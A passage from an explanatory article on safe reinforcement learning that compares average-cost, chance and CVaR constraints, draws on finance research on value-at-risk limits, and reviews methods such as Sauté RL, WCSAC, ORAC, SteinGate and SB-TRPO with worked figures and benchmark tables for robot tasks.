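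The CVaR limit catches this agent but would miss a rarer disaster. In 1,000 episodes, the worst tenth is 100 episodes. If one of them costs 2,500 and the rest cost nothing, they average 25 and the agent passes. In general, this limit allows a high cost x in a share 2.5/x of episodes, the same as an average budget of 2.5. That average budget would therefore guarantee the CVaR limit, but it would also reject an agent with a harmless cost of 3 in every episode. (These figures assume that no cost is negative.)

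A stricter limit can also change the kind of harm without reducing the total. The delivery robot from the earlier examples earns 10 on route A at no cost, 30 on route B at a cost of 500, and 10.5 on route C at a cost of 25. With an average budget of 25, it does best by taking B in 5% of episodes and A in the rest. A CVaR limit of 25 allows B in only 0.5% of episodes, for average earnings of 10.1, so the robot does better by always taking C. Its average cost is 25 under both limits, but the stricter one replaces rare, severe harm with mild harm in every episode.

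A chance constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot can also take route D, which earns 40 at a cost of 5,000. If the constraint lets up to 5% of episodes cost more than 25, the robot takes D in 5% of episodes and C in the rest, for an average cost of about 274.

### Why a limit on frequency neglects the worst cases

Economists worked out how a chance constraint affects investors long before anyone applied one to a trained agent. Banks commonly measure risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, calculated what an investor would do under a limit on VaR. The limit caps the probability that the investor ends below a set level of wealth, and the investor pursues the best expected outcome within that limit.

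A small example shows how the result arises. An investor has 100 to spend on separate payouts for three possible states of the economy. Payouts in the terrible state are expensive relative to their probability because everybody wants money then. With logarithmic utility, a standard model of mild risk aversion, an investor without a limit spends 90 on the good state and 5 on each of the others, in proportion to the three states' probabilities.

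| State | Probability | Price of a payout of 1 | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with a 5% limit on ending below 90 | Wealth with a limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.8125 | 110.8 | 110.0 | 107.2 |
| Bad | 5% | 0.0625 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Terrible | 5% | 0.125 | 40 | 39.7 | 58 |

1. With no limit, the investor ends below 90 in both the bad and the terrible state, or 10% of the time. To get down to 5%, the investor has to raise wealth to 90 in one of them.
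2. Raising it from 80 to 90 in the bad state costs 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625. Raising it from 40 to 90 in the terrible state costs 50 × 0.125 = 6.25, ten times as much. The investor therefore insures the bad state.
3. The money for this insurance has to come from the other two states, so wealth in the terrible state falls from 40 to 39.7.

Basak and Shapiro prove the general version for a market with continuous trading. The investor leaves the worst states uninsured, and the total probability of those states equals the permitted probability, regardless of starting wealth or attitude to risk. As the market falls toward those states, the investor may hold more stock than an investor with no limit, to try to get back above the floor.

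In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, the limit made losses in the worst states only 1% to 10% larger. The bigger problem is that a limit meant to prevent disasters does not reduce those losses.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss, measured as the value at today's prices of the shortfall below the floor. The last column of the table sets that limit at 4. The investor still takes the loss in the terrible state, where insurance is most expensive, but now has to insure part of it and ends with 58. In many realistic cases, they found that losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit. The ratio depends on how strict the expected-loss limit is. For a logarithmic investor with a three-month horizon and a 5% VaR limit, the ratio was 3.4 when expected loss was capped at 0.5% of starting wealth and 1.3 when it was capped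 at 2%.

Using a follow-up model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002) found that VaR limits usually make the whole market less volatile and severe losses less likely. But in some cases the limits made extreme losses more likely, typically when the permitted probability of exceeding the loss threshold was high.

### How far the result applies to agents

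Trained agents are likely to neglect the worst cases too. An agent that maximizes reward under a chance constraint will exceed the threshold in the episodes where staying below it would sacrifice the most reward. For a robot, those are probably the most crowded layouts. Once the agent is over the threshold, the constraint does not limit how far over it goes.

The robot's limit is less likely than the investor's to make the worst cases worse than they would be with no limit. The investor has a fixed sum to divide, so insuring one state leaves less for the others. Driving carefully in one layout doesn't make another layout more dangerous for the robot. Within an episode, though, the robot could face the investor's problem if driving carefully early on uses up battery power or time that it needs later.

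Basak and Shapiro's investor also differs from an agent in disliking large losses even without a limit. An agent has no reason to avoid harm unless the reward or the constraint supplies one. In that respect, it resembles a trader who keeps the profits but doesn't pay for the worst losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, argue that neither VaR nor CVaR, usually called expected shortfall in finance, restrains traders who care little about extreme losses. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) examines the same failure for a risk-neutral trader with limited liability.

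Those results rely on markets where a trader can promise to pay an enormous sum in one very unlikely state. An agent can't do the same if each episode's cost is capped, as in Safety Gym. Without a cap, the designer should take the warning seriously even when using CVaR.

Armstrong and Brigo found that a limit based on a more conventional, risk-averse utility function does restrain such traders. For an agent, a rough equivalent is to limit the average squared cost, so that one severe episode counts for more than many mild ones. A limit of 625 (25 squared) would allow an episode costing 2,500 once in 10,000 runs, while the CVaR limit would allow it once in 1,000.

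Another remedy is to apply the limit repeatedly. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) shows that VaR and expected-shortfall limits can restrain these traders if risk managers keep reapplying them and make them strict enough.

### Track the remaining budget

An agent can apply a limit continuously if it knows how much of its budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining share of the budget, z, to the information that the agent receives at every step. It starts at 1 and changes by the rule

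new z = old z − cost of the step/d

With a budget of 25, ten unsafe steps bring z down to 0.6. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty instead of the usual reward at every remaining step. The agent can therefore become more cautious as its budget runs down. Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy keeps every episode within budget with probability 1, if such a policy exists.

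In practice, the penalty is finite and training is imperfect. Sootla and colleagues added the method to three standard algorithms and tested them on a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright. They trained each version five times and ran 100 test episodes per training run. All the episodes stayed within budget, while Lagrangian agents sometimes went over. With 500 episodes per version and no violations, a violation rate of 0.6% remains plausible. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the budget.

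Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum task shows why an average limit can fail even when nothing happens by chance after the start. Agents with an average limit learned to favor the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was within budget, but in some episodes they behaved much like an agent with no limit. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from their own agent but kept the penalty, it became so cautious that it left much of the budget unused and did the task worse.

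Because this method's penalty is fixed, an agent that has gone over budget loses nothing more by causing further harm. Going over by 1 and going over by 900 bring the same penalty if they start at the same step and the episodes last equally long. If the agent can end an episode early, it also has a reason to do so. A designer could fix the first problem by making the penalty grow with the excess, and should record the full cost either way.

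### Penalize the predicted tail

Other methods keep the Lagrange multiplier but apply it to the tail of the cost distribution. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) train a critic, a network that predicts future cost, to estimate the whole distribution instead of only the average. They calculate CVaR from this distribution, penalize actions that raise it, and use it to adjust the multiplier.

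The simplest version assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, which makes CVaR at 10% the average plus about 1.75 standard deviations. For the opening case, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives about 63, but the true figure is 100. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the normal version may underestimate cost, and find that estimating the distribution in slices, called quantiles, leads to more cautious behavior.

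*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the multiplier stays too low and the agent keeps violating the limit. A designer can adjust the multiplier using the costs of completed episodes instead of the critic's estimates, though high-cost episodes may be too rare to give a steady signal.

Too much caution can also stop an agent from learning. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a maze with two routes to the goal. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 if there is a guard, which the agent can't see in advance. The cost limit is 5.

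| Chance of a guard | Average cost of short route | CVaR at 5% of short route | WCSAC runs that learned the long route | ORAC runs that learned the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.7 | 20 | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 20 | 30% | 80% |

An agent with a limit on average cost took the short route in all ten training runs at each setting, because that route earns more and meets the limit. WCSAC often got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. When it explores uncertain actions, it uses a higher estimate of reward and a lower estimate of tail cost than the critics' average predictions, which leads it to try the long route. When the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the long route has a higher average cost than the short one, so the designer is accepting more total harm to avoid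 the worst episodes.

The loss of reward can be large. In a simulated building with random power cuts, the agent had to keep rooms comfortable while limiting its demand on the grid. With a limit of 720, the average-cost method had a CVaR at 5% of 861 and a return of −606. ORAC reduced the CVaR to 703, but its return was −1,299.

### Put safety first during training

SteinGate, published in July 2026, doesn't trade reward against cost in a single update. It compares the costs of recent episodes with a distribution that the designer considers acceptable. If they are close enough, training improves reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward and only reduces cost. Chemingui and colleagues compared it with four other methods over six training runs of ten million steps each. These are the results on PointGoal1 in the last fifth of training, with a budget of 25:

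| Method | Episodes within budget | Average return of those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, which limits average cost | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3% | 14.3 |
| Simmer, which varies Sauté RL's budget during training | 85.8% | 12.3 |
| EVO, which models extreme costs statistically | 98.8% | 3.7 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |

SteinGate kept nearly as many episodes within budget as EVO and earned over twice as much reward. But like a chance constraint, this table considers only how often episodes exceed the budget, not by how much. If the remaining 1.3% of episodes each had a cost of 1,000, CVaR at 10% would be at least 130. Sauté RL's 56.3% shows how far a trained agent can fall short of what is proved for optimal policies.

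Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the cost limit at zero because, they argue, a positive budget makes no sense when any violation would be catastrophic. But with a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, and methods such as CPO tend to learn to avoid the task. For example, if a robot keeps bumping into things in a room where it could earn reward, the quickest way to reduce its cost is to stay out, but then it never learns to move through the room safely.

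SB-TRPO therefore requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the fastest possible reduction in cost, 75% in the main experiments. The update can use the remaining freedom to increase reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, an ideal version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

In five training runs per task, 98% to 100% of episodes had no violations on two speed-limit tasks and on Car Circle, a driving task. On the harder pushing and goal tasks, this share was 66% to 79%. On PointGoal2, 68% of episodes had no violations and the average cost across all episodes was 18, so the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56. CPO, also with a limit of zero, had no violations in 86% of episodes on that task, but its return was negative.

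Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit for the older methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, those agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. Training alone didn't make the agents reliable enough on the harder tasks, so the researchers recommend combining their method with safeguards at deployment.

### When tightening the limit fails

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether stricter constraints could bring the worst episodes within budget while the agent still did its task. They ran 38 configurations on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with one training run each, using four kinds of constraint:

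- Thirteen runs predicted whether the robot could stay safe from its current state. Some pursued reward only where the prediction was favorable.
- Four gave the robot its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- Twelve adjusted the multiplier using the costs of the last ten episodes, with more weight on the high ones.
- Nine predicted the distribution of future costs and penalized its upper end.

All four failed as described earlier for PointGoal1, with return collapsing before CVaR at 10% came within budget. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero while CVaR remained between 200 and 420. The settings that kept a high return had almost no penalty, and their average cost was far over budget.

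Some of these methods used very noisy estimates. With ten episodes, CVaR at 10% is the cost of the worst episode, so a single unlucky episode can raise the multiplier sharply. This noise might explain part of the failure in the third group, but not in the others.

Tetteh and Fleming had much more success with locomotion, the tasks with a speed limit. Their method, OQ-SAC, combines a penalty on predicted tail cost with ORAC's optimistic exploration. It met the CVaR limit in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d, where the other run reached 28.3. Simpler methods also worked on HalfCheetah and Hopper:

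| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: CVaR | Hopper: return | Hopper: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalizing average cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC, without optimistic exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, average budget of 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower average budget (one run) | 1,693 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

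The second row suggests that penalizing the tail wasn't necessary here. All three versions of OQ-SAC used a fixed weight on cost, chosen separately for each task, and that choice may have mattered more than either of the method's special features. A fixed weight is in effect the fixed penalty that constrained training was meant to replace. The last row used average budgets of 10 and 5. Only a budget of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, but a looser one was enough on these tasks. The exception was PPO-Lagrangian, which failed on HalfCheetah with all three budgets tested.

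### Why locomotion was easier

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all of its test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of test episodes were both safe and high in return.

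Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of them must have a cost of 25 or less, and so must all of the other 90. An agent that meets the CVaR limit therefore has at least 91 safe episodes in 100. The definition doesn't determine whether those episodes also earn a good return. A running robot can probably stay safe in every episode by going a little slower, whereas a navigating robot may face a layout with hazards in its way.

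Tetteh and Fleming tested the idea within one task, using their PointGoal1 runs with different numbers of hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. The robot trained with two hazards didn't fit the pattern because it barely did the task.

Each number of hazards had only one training run, and none of the runs met the limit. The penalty per unit of cost stayed at 0.06 throughout. At that rate, even an episode with a cost of 41 loses only about 2.5 points of reward, out of a return of nearly 28. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a higher penalty would have made the robot safe with one hazard.

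The comparison between task types has a similar weakness. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task. The two groups also differ in rewards, costs and how much the surroundings vary, and any of these could explain the result.

Other studies also make it doubtful that navigation is inherently uncontrollable:

| Study | Task and budget | Training steps | Safety result | Return |
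|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming, stricter constraints | PointGoal1, 25 | Mostly 1 million | CVaR at 10% above about 130 | Near zero |
| McCarthy and colleagues, ORAC | Modified PointGoal1, 10 | 5 million | CVaR at 25% of 10.0 | 32.8 |
| Chemingui and colleagues, SteinGate | PointGoal1, 25 | 10 million | 98.7% of episodes within budget | 9.8 in those episodes |

ORAC gave up little reward. The average-cost method earned 35.1 on the same modified task, and its CVaR at the 25% level was 31. On PointButton1, ORAC's CVaR was 12.7, slightly over the limit. But McCarthy and colleagues shortened episodes to 400 steps, made each step cover more simulated time, and measured the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth. Nobody has run all these methods for the same number of steps and reported the same measure. Until someone does, a designer whose agent fails after a million steps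 should try longer training before concluding the task is impossible.

### Match the limit to the harm

The right limit depends on whether safety in one episode can make up for harm in another, and on how much worse exceeding it by a lot is than exceeding it by a little.

| Kind of harm | Suitable limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small harms that add up across episodes | Average cost | Tire wear |
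| Harm that is equally bad whatever the excess | Chance constraint | Arriving after the customer's office has closed |
| Harm that varies in severity and is tolerable if rare | CVaR, with a cap on the worst episode | Damage to parcels |
| Harm that builds up during an episode | Per-episode cap | A patient's total dose of a drug |
| A single event that nobody can undo | Per-step rule | Hitting a person |

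A robot can have several of these limits at once. Its designer should measure and limit each kind of harm separately, because under a single total, a reduction in tire wear could offset a collision.

The designer can set a CVaR limit by working backward from the worst acceptable event. If an episode costing 2,500 is tolerable once in 10,000 runs, CVaR at 10% must be at most 2,500 × 0.0001/0.1 = 2.5. If that is too strict on ordinary minor harm, the designer can limit CVaR at 1% to 25 instead. Both limits allow the 2,500-cost episode equally often, but the second allows a cost of 25 in every episode.

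Lowering the average budget is the easiest change to try first because it needs no new algorithm. The designer can train agents with budgets of 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, measure each saved agent's CVaR and task success, and choose the one with the highest task success among those within the CVaR limit. The chosen agent then needs a new test. If no agent passes, the designer can try a method that tracks the remaining budget or penalizes the tail of the cost distribution.

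SB-TRPO's results show that training alone can't enforce a per-step rule. The designer needs a safeguard outside the agent, such as a speed governor or a program that blocks unsafe actions. A blocking program has to predict what each action will do, so the designer also has to test it, including on the surfaces and in the crowds where the robot will work.

A designer should not give the task to an agent if neither a skilled person nor a very cautious controller can do it within the limit, since more training is then unlikely to help. The same applies if every agent that meets the limit still does very little of the task after longer training and a better choice of penalty. Loosening the limit until some agent passes would defeat the limit's purpose.

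The designer should also refuse if nobody can run enough tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot hits a person in fewer than one in 100,000 episodes takes about 300,000 episodes without a collision, or a well-tested way to estimate rare events from fewer episodes.

A refusal can apply to just part of a task. If a delivery robot passes its tests on quiet routes but fails in crowded corridors, it can take the quiet routes while a person handles the crowded ones. The designer then has to test whether the robot reliably recognizes a crowded corridor and stops before entering it.
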